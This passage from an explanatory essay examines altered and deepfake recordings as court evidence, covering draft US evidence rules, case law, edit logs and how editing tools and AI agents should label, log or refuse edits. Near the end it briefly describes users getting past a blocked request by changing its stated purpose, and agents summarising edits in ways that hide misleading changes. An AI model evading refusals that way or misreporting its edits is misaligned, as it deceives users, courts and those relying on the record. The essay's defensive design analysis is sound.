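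If the auditor kept the original recording, an examiner can repeat the noise reduction on it and show that this step explains the header and the signs of processing. Anyone can also listen to the original at 7:42 to hear whether the manager said "I did not approve the payment."

The dispute is then about whether the manager said the words in the original. If the company's lawyers computed a hash of the original on the afternoon of the call, the manager has to argue that the auditor forged 12 minutes of conversation within a few hours. The telephone company's record of the call's time and length, and test recordings from the same recorder, would make that harder to believe. If the auditor had overwritten the original with the cleaned-up version, none of this would help, and the inquiry would have to rely mainly on the auditor's word.

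Disclosing the processing at the start is easier than explaining it after an accusation. A one-line note such as "traffic noise reduced, original available on request" leaves the manager's examiner with nothing surprising to reveal.

### How common false denials are

People disowned genuine recordings before voice clones were widely available. Schiff and colleagues mention Jim Fouts, an American mayor who in 2017 called recordings of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes" although experts had confirmed they were genuine. Sometimes opponents of the person recorded call the recording fake. In Gabon, a video showed the president looking healthy, and an allegation that it was a deepfake helped provoke an unsuccessful coup.

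Few court cases are known in which a party called a genuine recording fake. Starling Lab (2026) says that very few deepfakes have turned up as evidence, but that parties have begun to call authentic evidence fake without any supporting material. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* describes a research project that, by about mid-2025, had found no use of the tactic in proceedings over mass atrocities, where videos filmed by witnesses are often important.

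These observations don't show how often people falsely call genuine recordings fake, because nobody knows how many genuine recordings people could have denied. Many trial rulings go unpublished, settlements are often confidential, and workplace inquiries seldom leave a public record. Some people with a genuine recording may never come forward because they expect the other side to call it fake. Researchers can count a denial as false only after somebody has shown that the recording is genuine, so they miss the most successful false denials.

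## Whether courts need new rules for altered recordings

When one party offers a recording and the other calls it fake, an American judge must first decide whether the jury may hear it. The decision depends on how much proof of authenticity the rules of evidence require and which party must provide it.

### The present test and a stricter one from 1958

Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item to produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party claims it is. For a recording, the judge considers only whether a reasonable jury could find it genuine, and the jury decides whether it is. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

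Suppose the company sues the manager, using the recorded call from which the auditor has deleted "not". The auditor testifies, "I made this recording, and that is the manager's voice." That testimony would normally be enough for the jury to hear the call. The manager can testify that a word is missing, but the judge would usually leave the jury to decide whom to believe.

In *United States v. McKeever* (1958), a federal trial court in New York set out seven conditions for admitting a tape. They would raise these questions about the auditor's call:

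| Condition in *McKeever* | Question about the call |
|---|---|
| The device could record the conversation | Could the recorder pick up both voices on a telephone call? |
| The operator was competent | Did the auditor know how to use it? |
| The recording is authentic and correct | Does it match what the two people said? |
| Nobody has made changes, additions or deletions | Has anyone removed "not", muted the account number or reduced the traffic noise? |
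| The proponent shows how the recording was preserved | Who has held the file since the call? |
| The speakers are identified | How does the witness know that this is the manager? |
| The conversation was voluntary and in good faith, without inducement | Did anyone pressure the manager to answer? |

The fourth condition covers the missing word. Read literally, it would also exclude a copy with the account number muted, even if both sides wanted the number hidden. Some federal appeals courts adopted the list in the 1970s, but courts now generally treat it as guidance. A dishonest auditor could lie in answer to all seven questions, but the manager's lawyer could check each answer, such as who had access to the file.

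### The two steps in draft Rule 901(c)

The committee's working draft of a new Rule 901(c) keeps the low standard for most recordings and raises it when there is evidence of a deepfake. To trigger the higher standard, the challenger must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item "in whole or in part". If the challenger does so, the judge may admit the item only if the proponent shows that it is more likely than not authentic. One sentence in the report's summary puts the burden of showing authenticity on the challenger, apparently by mistake, because the text of the draft rule puts it on the proponent.

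Suppose the auditor used a neural editor to insert "whole", so that the manager seems to say, "I did not approve the whole payment." A colleague who was in the manager's office swears that the manager never said the word, and an examiner finds signs of synthesis at that point in the recording. The company would have to persuade the judge that the recording was probably genuine. According to the draft's explanatory note, testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough, since such a witness may have been fooled. If the judge admitted the recording, the manager could still tell the jury that it was fake.

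The second step could change the outcome of real cases. In a memo for the May meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, describes *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a Virginia dispute over a recorded telephone call. The defendant said the voice on the recording was a deepfake, but the court accepted it because a witness who knew the defendant's voice had identified it. Capra considers such identification insufficient because a good voice clone can deceive people who know the speaker.

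The amount of evidence needed for the first step is less clear. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Department of Justice on the committee, asked how anyone could show that AI had fabricated an item if such fakes were undetectable. Capra suggested that a challenger could point to the item's origin on a particular device, or to its place among other, genuine files. Furman thought the step might be fairly easy, because a defendant could swear that he was not the person in a video. Accepting a sworn denial as enough would let a liar force the proponent into an expensive dispute, but requiring more could keep an honest manager who can't afford an examiner from ever reaching the second step.

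The draft doesn't deal directly with lawyers who tell jurors that no recording can be trusted. The note says judges can already stop this. It cites a 2019 appeal decision that upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easily people can fake text messages. The demonstration had no connection with the messages in his case.

### Why a manual splice would fall outside the draft

If the auditor cuts "not" by hand, the low standard of Rule 901(a) still applies because no generative AI is involved, but the draft could apply if a neural editor removes the word and generates new sound at the join. Both files would contain the same false sentence, and the manager might be unable to tell which kind of software the auditor had used.

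Capra told the committee that the limit was deliberate because other fakes are much easier to detect. That is doubtful for a one-word deletion, since a plain splice can leave very little for software or an examiner to find. Furman asked whether the rule should cover every claim of fakery, which would also remove the need to define generative AI. Capra replied that this would change settled law on other evidence, such as social media posts. A narrower solution would apply the higher standard to any recording once there is evidence that somebody has changed its meaning. The manager would then have to produce evidence about the missing word, which matters more than the software used to make the edit.

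### Draft Rule 707 and AI-enhanced recordings

Draft Rule 707 covers AI output that a party openly presents as such. American federal courts already test the reliability of expert testimony under Rule 702, but a party might avoid that test by offering a machine's conclusion without an expert. In the committee's example, a witness who merely "pressed the button" presents a facial recognition result without knowing how the system works.

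Under the version the committee revised in May 2026, the proponent would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods that were applied reliably. This would ordinarily require an expert, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The proponent would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

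The rule would apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if a human witness gave it. Neither the draft nor its note mentions enhanced recordings, so the rule's effect on them is uncertain. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) lists AI-enhanced images among the kinds of evidence that litigators now see offered as if their reliability were obvious.

There is a good argument that Rule 707 should cover generative enhancement. An examiner who told the jury that a word half hidden by traffic was "can't" would be giving an expert opinion, and playing a clear, generated "can't" presents the jury with the same conclusion. The argument is weaker for a filter that only turns down noise. In *Puloka*, the defence offered its enhanced video through an expert, so the court could already test the method. Rule 707 would matter if no expert testified and the auditor just played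 the enhanced call and said that it was now easier to hear.

The draft applies more clearly to a detector's result. If the manager's lawyer offered a printout showing an 86% chance that the call was fake, the lawyer would probably have to prove that the detector was reliable on noisy telephone calls. Under the note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether its output can be reproduced and whether independent evaluators have had access to it.

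The version of the rule published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated" evidence, a term many commenters found too broad. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice argued that the rule could make ordinary surveillance footage harder to admit. Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported in February 2026 that the Department of Justice predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation".

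### The case for waiting

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed all federal trial judges about deepfakes. Of the 931 who responded (about 45%), only 15, or 1.6%, had encountered a deepfake challenge. Of the rest, 82% said they would require some initial evidence before considering such a claim. Most judges would therefore apply the first step of the draft even if no rule required it.

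Recent cases suggest that courts can reject weak claims under the existing rules. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing a Nevada casino said that somebody had added words he never said to video of an incident, and pointed to a 2.44-second jolt. The judge watched the footage, considered a forensic analyst's report from the casino and found no evidence of alteration. An Iowa appeals court rejected a defendant's suggestion that a video of sexual abuse might be a deepfake, because nothing in the record supported it.

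The Department of Justice also fears that a special rule would encourage people to claim that evidence is fake, which would delay trials and force prosecutors to routinely hire experts. Others on the committee pointed out that judges have long dealt with forgeries and that knowingly presenting a fake is already a crime.

In an essay quoted in Capra's memo, law professor Ed Cheng argues that jurors will adjust. As fakes become common, jurors will be less inclined to trust a recording just because it is a recording, and will give more weight to the witness who presents it. He notes that courts generally have no special rule for eyewitness identification, although it is less reliable than most people think. Capra replies that fakes could deceive jurors for a long time before they adjust. Greater suspicion would also make jurors more likely to doubt genuine recordings, which listeners already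 sometimes reject.

### The case for acting

The survey counts only challenges that judges noticed, so it misses fakes that nobody challenged. It also leaves out state courts, which hear most family disputes. Judge Erica Yew of California told NBC News that she knew of no central place where courts could report faked evidence, and she believes such evidence is much more common than public reports suggest. A narrow majority of the federal judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge still favoured a rule.

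Courts have also begun to disagree. In *Matter of M.S.* (2026), New York's highest court considered videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. It held 4 to 3 that nobody had properly authenticated them. The majority gave little weight to the room's match with the real one, since a forger can build a fake around genuine details. Judge Singas, dissenting, cited the federal draft and objected that a party would now need an expert whenever an opponent "cries 'deepfake'", even if the opponent had no evidence. A federal rule wouldn't bind New York, but many states model their rules on the federal ones.

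Two cases show that people do submit fabricated recordings, though neither clearly supports the draft rule. One judge in the survey described a defendant who had pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by fabricating audiovisual evidence that led to another person's indictment. The description fits *United States v. Hernandez* (2026), a case from the Western District of Texas in which the false material came from an informant. The court did not decide whether the material was a deepfake, a question that arose only at sentencing, so nobody has established that generative AI was the source. Rule 901(c) would not have prevented the indictment either, because the rules on authentication don't apply to grand juries.

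In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a California housing case, the plaintiffs submitted a video of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared it with an authentic recording of the same woman and found that her accent, pauses and gestures were very different and that the mouth didn't match the words. The metadata of one video listed an iPhone 6 as the source, but the plaintiffs' account required features found only on much later models. Kolakowski dismissed the case as a sanction, without needing a new rule.

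Capra called the video one of the worst deepfakes ever. Kolakowski was also suspicious of other material from the plaintiffs, but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to analyse it. Under the draft rule, once the defendants had produced some evidence of fabrication, the plaintiffs would have had to prove that the material was genuine. The rule would therefore help mainly with material that is harder to assess than the video that made *Mendones* famous.

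### The Boston panels and what followed

In May 2026 the committee neither sent Rule 707 forward nor published Rule 901(c) for comment, as Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* explains. The committee wanted to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers first. Furman had pointed out that 901(c) could not take effect until 1 December 2028 even if the committee published it that summer. Waiting for the autumn meeting added another year.

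Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists discussing Rule 707 at the Boston meeting on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. On the deepfake panel, experts from OpenAI and Meta warned that it would become increasingly hard to tell whether audio and video evidence was authentic. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) notes that few cases had been reported. The committee appeared to be split.

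The companies' warning can support either side. If detection is getting harder, jurors need more protection, but a judge who can't hear the forgery either is poorly placed to screen recordings for them. A judge does have one advantage over jurors, the power to order a party, before the jury hears anything, to produce the original file, the recording device and the record of who held them.

Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, which suggests they had not yet formally abandoned it. In May the committee had said it aimed to perfect a deepfake rule and keep it in reserve until courts needed it. Having a draft ready would save some time, but the rule would still need public comment and approval by several bodies, including the Supreme Court.

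### Louisiana, California and England

Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it. A lawyer who offers false or artificially manipulated evidence without disclosing the problem can face sanctions if they knew or should have known about it. The company's lawyer would therefore have good reason to ask the auditor for the original call and compare the two files, whether the suspected edit was a splice or a clone. The duty doesn't apply to people who represent themselves.

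California kept a low general standard similar to the federal one. A 2025 bill, SB 11, would have required the state's Judicial Council to develop rules for assessing claims that AI had generated or altered evidence, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state's Evidence Code already shifts the burden of proof for one narrow category, images printed from video or digital files. Courts presume that such a print accurately shows the stored image. If the other side introduces evidence that it doesn't, the party offering the print must prove that it probably does. This resembles the two steps of Rule 901(c) but applies whether or not AI was involved, and it concerns the accuracy of the print, not whether someone faked the stored image.

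In civil cases in England and Wales, a party who receives a recording through disclosure is treated as accepting that it is authentic unless they serve notice in time that the other side must prove it at trial. They don't need evidence of fabrication to serve this notice. For criminal trials, *R v Robson* (1972) required initial evidence of a tape's origin and history up to its production in court. Neither rule depends on how somebody altered the recording. The civil rule saves money when nobody disputes the recording, but it lets a party demand proof without giving a reason.

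### Who can afford the experts

Each rule makes a different party pay first:

| Rule | Who is likely to need an expert first | Consequence for the auditor's call |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(a) | The challenger, to persuade the jury | The manager pays to explain the missing word |
| *McKeever*, applied strictly | The proponent | The company may pay even if the manager accepts the recording |
| Draft 901(c) | The challenger, then the proponent | The manager pays first unless other evidence is enough |
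| Draft 707 | Whoever offers the AI output | The company pays to defend an enhanced copy, or the manager to defend a detector's result |

A large company can afford these costs more easily than a manager who has just lost a job. In *DeMissie*, the casino's side had a forensic report and the plaintiff had no rebuttal. Strict rules for the party offering a recording can also hurt poorer people. A victim with only a copy of a threatening voicemail may be unable to pay an examiner, which is a reason to require some evidence of fakery before making the victim prove the recording is genuine.

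Rule 707 could be particularly expensive. National Law Review expects hearings on training data and error rates to become routine, and developers may refuse to reveal how their proprietary tools work. Federal public defenders support the rule despite the cost, because they already see prosecutors offer AI analysis without an expert. Defenders can ask a court to pay for their own expert, whereas people in civil cases usually have to pay for theirs.

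Federal judges can reduce the imbalance by appointing a neutral expert under Rule 706, and in most civil cases they can decide how the parties share the fee. A cheaper first step is to order the company to hand over an exact copy of the original recording, with its hash and the names of everyone who has held it. If the word "not" is still audible at 7:42 in that copy, both sides can hear it without an expert.

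## What a tool should log, label or refuse for common editing requests

A judge can order the company to hand over the original call only if somebody still has it. An editing program can help by keeping the imported file unaltered and logging each change as the user makes it. Neither step interrupts the user, so in the author's judgment the program should do both by default. It should add a label, ask a question or refuse only when the original and the log would not protect later listeners.

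The table applies the five views to nine requests. Supporters of these views haven't discussed every request, so some entries are inferences from their principles. The last column gives what the author judges to be the least burdensome response, in addition to keeping the original and a log.

| Request | Forensic | Marked cuts | Deception | Provenance | Consent | Author's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
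| Reduce noise | Log settings | Accept | Accept unless the noise matters | Record | Accept | Proceed |
| Mute an account number | Log | Use a tone | Accept unless it hides evidence | Record | Accept | Proceed with a tone |
| Export a clip | Log | State what is missing | Accept unless the omission misleads | Record | Accept | Label with times |
| Remove filler words | Log | Mark | Accept unless hesitation matters | Record | Accept | Proceed; label if others' speech |
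| Correct one's own word | Reject as enhancement | Mark | Accept unless someone relies on the old word | Record | Accept | Proceed; mark the file |
| Reconstruct an inaudible word | Leave the gap | Label as a guess | Disclose | Record | Ask the speaker | Label as a guess |
| Change another person's word | Reject as enhancement | Reject if the meaning changes | Depends on use | Record | Require consent | Ask about consent and use; label |
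| Reorder answers | Reject as enhancement | Reject if the meaning changes | Depends on use | Record | Ask or refuse | Ask about use; label |
| Make an edit undetectable for a hearing | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject | Refuse | Refuse |

The views agree on the first and last rows and differ most over changed words.

### Reasons and objections

The reasons and replies below are also the author's.

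If a noise reduction filter only turns sound down, the tool should apply it without asking the user a question, because it rarely changes a sentence. The strongest objection is that the filter may remove a faint "Say no" without the user noticing, though anyone with the original can still hear it. If the tool generates new speech, it should treat the request as a reconstruction. EU rules make a similar distinction. According to the law firm Covington, the Commission's draft guidelines exempted noise reduction from marking but not the removal of objects from pictures. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* reports that the adopted version keeps an exemption for standard editing.

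**Muting an account number.** Listeners who hear a tone know that something is missing, but they can't check what it was. A stated reason helps a reviewer who has the original. Axon, an American maker of police cameras, lets users choose a reason for each redaction from a list and attaches the resulting log to the redacted file.

A tool can easily label an exported clip with its place in the recording, such as "7:20 to 8:00 of a 12-minute call". But if a manager gives an answer in the clip and takes it back at 9:00, viewers won't learn that from the label. The tool should ask whether the rest of the recording changes the clip's meaning only if the user mentions a dispute, because asking every user would be tiresome.

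**Remove filler words.** People can tidy their own podcasts without a warning. In someone else's speech the hesitations may matter, so the edit should carry the note "hesitations removed". One note in the programme description can cover all the cuts, which avoids cluttering ordinary interviews.

When speakers ask to **correct their own words**, they have already consented, so a machine-readable mark in the file is enough. But changing a question can change the meaning of someone else's answer. If an auditor corrects "Did you approve the payment?" to "Did you approve the first payment?", the manager's denial now concerns a different payment. When another person replies to the corrected words, the tool should treat the edit as a change to both people's speech.

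A user may ask the program to **reconstruct an inaudible word**. The new word is a guess, and the label saying so may get separated from the file. For a hearing, the program should therefore offer noise reduction instead and leave the word marked "inaudible" in the transcript. An audiobook narrator who has the script can treat the repair as a correction.

When a user asks to change a word in another person's speech, the tool can ask whether that person consented and how the recording will be used. These questions can stop a careless user, and a dishonest user who lies may have to explain the false answer later. The main objection is that satirists can't get consent. The tool could let them make the edit but add a permanent, audible mark to the recording.

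When a user asks to reorder answers, the program can let a question and its answer move together and add a general note. Documentary makers often move whole exchanges for clarity, and asking them about each move would annoy them. If an answer ends up after a different question, the program should ask how the recording will be used.

A tool should refuse to **make an edit undetectable for a hearing**, because the user wants to hide something the court would rely on. The strongest objection is that editors smooth joins every day, so a forger can get the same help by not mentioning the hearing. The refusal will stop only people who reveal their purpose, but it hardly inconveniences honest users.

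### The edit log

Amped Software's *Hands Off the Keyboard* (2017) quotes a test from ASTM, an American standards body, that requires notes to let a comparably trained person understand the processing steps. The author's specification would also let that person repeat the edit and check the result. The log must record the hashes of the input and output, the operation, the time ranges, the versions of the tool and model, the settings and the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices). It must also record whether the software synthesised anything.

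For a neural edit, the log should give separate time ranges for the removed word, the sound the model generated, and the unedited speech that passed through the codec.

Suppose the trainer uses a neural editor to make the classroom version of the auditor's call. After two entries for importing and transcribing the file, this invented entry covers the deletion of "not":

```
Entry            3
Previous entry   hash 5be0...
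Time             4 March, 09:12:40
Account          trainer-07
Stated use       staff training
Input            call.wav, SHA-256 7f3a..., length 12:00.00
Output           call-demo.wav, SHA-256 a80d..., length 11:59.80
Operation        delete one word, generate sound at the join
Word removed     7:42.30-7:42.50 in the input
Sound replaced   7:42.18-7:42.62 in the input
Sound generated  7:42.18-7:42.42 in the output
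Re-encoded       7:40.00-7:45.80 in the output
Tool             ExampleEdit 4.2
Model            speech model 1.3, hash 19cc...
Settings         margin 0.12 s, randomness 0.8
Random seed      48213
Synthesised      yes, 0.24 s in the manager's voice
```

An examiner with both files can test this entry. If the program saved the output without loss, the samples outside the re-encoded passage should match the original, with those after it offset by 0.20 seconds. A difference at 3:00 would show that the log is incomplete or wrong. The examiner can also rerun the model with the same settings and seed, though a different processor may produce a slightly different file.

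To make later changes to the log detectable, the program can chain its entries together. If *eₙ* is an entry and *H* the hash function, each new hash includes the previous one:

*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, *eₙ*)

Changing entry 3 then breaks every link after it. But someone who deletes the last three of ten entries leaves seven that still verify. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes software that filters what an AI assistant receives from a shared screen, acknowledges this weakness in its own log. Anyone who controls the whole log could also rewrite it and calculate a new chain. Sending the latest hash to somebody else, such as the company's lawyer, makes both changes detectable as long as the hash arrives before the tampering.

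Even a complete log can't prove that call.wav was unaltered when the trainer imported it, that the trainer was the person using the account, or that the stated use was the real one. It also doesn't record edits made in another program.

### Records that existing tools keep

Consumer editors keep histories mainly so that users can undo mistakes. Descript saves versions as people work and records the user and date for each, according to its *Version history*. A reviewer could compare two versions, but the user and date alone don't show which word changed or which model generated its replacement. The online music editor Soundtrap saves a version when the user leaves a project. Opening an old version creates a separate project without the other versions, according to Soundtrap's *Restoring project versions*.

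Photoshop can keep a history log with three levels of detail, from when the program was opened and closed to a full record of edits. Adobe's *Set History Log preferences* recommends the log for legal and other uses. But the user has to switch it on, so someone who didn't expect a dispute may have no record.

The report is a main feature of forensic software. Amped Software's *The Report* (2016) describes the task as documenting that "you received A, you did B, and you produced C", which can take a long time to do by hand when using several consumer tools. Amped FIVE, the company's image and video processing program, generates the report automatically. West Midlands Police (2023), an English force that uses the program, said nobody had challenged its results in court. If someone did, the force would use the report to show what it had done and the program's saved chain of steps to repeat the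 work.

Police evidence systems are better at recording who handled a file. Ohio State Highway Patrol's *Evidence Audit Trail* (2023) lists 27 events for one patrol-car video over five days, including the light bar triggering the recording, the upload, and each time an officer opened the file, with the officer's IP address. The first SHA-256 hash appears 78 minutes after the recording stopped, although the system had checked the upload with another kind of hash a minute earlier. The trail is strong evidence of custody after the upload but much weaker evidence of what happened to the file before it.

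Some proposals for AI tools include ways to trace a result. *OmniEye* (2026), a system for analysing body-camera video, lets officers correct the AI's findings but keeps the original output and records each correction alongside it, with the old value, the new value and the reviewer's identity. Editing software could do the same for transcripts, so a reviewer could see whether the speech recogniser or the user had left out "not". *AuditWeave* (2026) proposes letting an auditor start from one conclusion and see the evidence behind it in order. In audio editing software, this would let a listener select 7:42 in the exported file and see every edit that affected that moment.

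### Who keeps the log and who can read it

An auditor who holds the only copy of the log can delete it, but giving it to the software company may leave a record of a confidential call on that company's server. In my judgment, the detailed log should stay with the original recording, under the user's or employer's control, and an outside party should receive only the latest hash. That party could then detect a missing or altered log without learning what anyone said.

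The log also doesn't need to contain the speech. PerceptFence records its decisions without the words that prompted them. Similarly, Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) says that the audit trail for Draft One, which drafts police reports from body-camera audio, shows whether an officer added spoken narration but doesn't store it. Even so, an entry reading "muted 5:30 to 5:36, informant's name" reveals that there was an informant. It is safer to use neutral codes in the log and keep the explanation in a restricted file.

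Users should also be able to keep the history private. Adobe's *Secure your image's attribution and history data with Content Credentials* recommends publishing a picture's history to a cloud store that it describes as public and persistent. That may suit a photographer who wants credit, but it would be a poor default for the auditor's call.

Keeping too little can make a log useless. In July 2025 the digital rights group EFF reported that Axon's Draft One kept no record of which words in a police report came from the AI. Axon's 2026 guide describes an option to keep the first AI draft, but the option is off by default and doesn't save the officer's later edits. California's Penal Code section 13663 now requires agencies to keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as they keep the official report. The trail must identify the person who used the AI and any footage used to create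 the report. Police groups opposed the bill, according to the California Assembly, while public defenders argued in a California Senate press release that "due process requires transparency".

That law covers AI-written police reports, but its retention rule would work for edited recordings too. The log would be kept for at least as long as the original, and deletion of both would be suspended when a dispute begins. The Ohio system had scheduled the patrol video for deletion after two years, but cancelled the deletion when an officer added the video to a case. A podcaster who expects no dispute could delete the project and its log together.

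In litigation, the other side may ask for the log along with the recording. Swanson and Nevins (2025) advise in *From DVR to Discovery* that full or partial footage produced for a court should come with custody records. The New York courts' *People v Torres footnote 7 exhibit* is a body-camera log that lists individual button presses. According to a note on it, the time when an officer tried to start or stop recording could be used to challenge the officer's credibility.

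A software company shouldn't release a customer's log just because someone asks. The California law bars companies that supply AI report-writing tools from sharing an agency's data except for the agency's own purposes or under a court order, but lets them access it to fix and improve their systems. A workplace inquiry may not involve a judge, so I would expect the employer to give the manager the log and a copy of the original before relying on an edited call.

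### When an AI agent makes the edits

An AI agent can turn one instruction into dozens of edits. Descript's *Underlord* describes an agent that cuts clips, mixes audio and adds captions from plain-language requests. Descript calls the agent non-deterministic and warns that the same prompt can cost different amounts on different runs. The log should list the operations the agent carried out, because repeating the prompt may not reproduce them.

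Suppose the auditor asks an agent to turn the call into a five-minute podcast. The agent reduces the traffic noise, removes 60 hesitations, mutes the account number, cuts several minutes and moves one of the manager's answers. "Edited for length and clarity" would be an accurate summary, but it would hide the edit most likely to mislead. In the author's judgment, the agent can group routine edits into a count with a link to the log, but it should report these individually:

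- any word it added, removed or replaced in a sentence, with the wording before and after, apart from filler words
- any answer that now follows a different question
- any generated speech, including sound at a join
- any passage where the transcript was uncertain and the edit depended on it
- any requested step it skipped or couldn't complete

The agent should present this list once, before export, because asking about each edit separately would encourage the auditor to approve everything without reading. Descript advises users to check Underlord's work on complex tasks. It also lets them send prompts without opening the project, so they may not see the edits happen.

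Now suppose that halfway through, the auditor says the company's lawyer wants to use the recording as a court exhibit, where the missing hesitations may matter. The author would have the agent respond as follows:

1. Stop editing, and label the podcast version as edited.
2. Keep that version and its log, because somebody may already have received a copy.
3. Find the original, check its hash and make a new working copy.
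4. Ask which passage the lawyer needs and what the court requires the lawyer to hide.
5. Make only those changes, and supply any noise-reduced version as a separate file.
6. Give the lawyer a list of the podcast edits.

Returning to the original is much better than undoing the edits one by one. Descript's *Revert or rollback changes made by Underlord* explains that the agent's checkpoints last only for the current session. After that, users have to rely on the version history, where restoring an old version affects every composition in the project and so could also overwrite the podcast. If the original is missing, the agent should tell the lawyer and not generate replacements for the deleted words.

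The purpose can also change in the other direction, as when the agent refuses to hide a cut in a court exhibit and the auditor then calls the file a podcast. The agent should take both statements into account. Draft One's audit trail is designed to reveal a similar change, in which an officer whose request was blocked alters the stated type of incident to get a draft. Both the officer and the auditor may simply be correcting a mistake. The agent should ask whether anyone still plans to use the file at the hearing, log the answer and continue only with a version that carries an audible mark at the cut.
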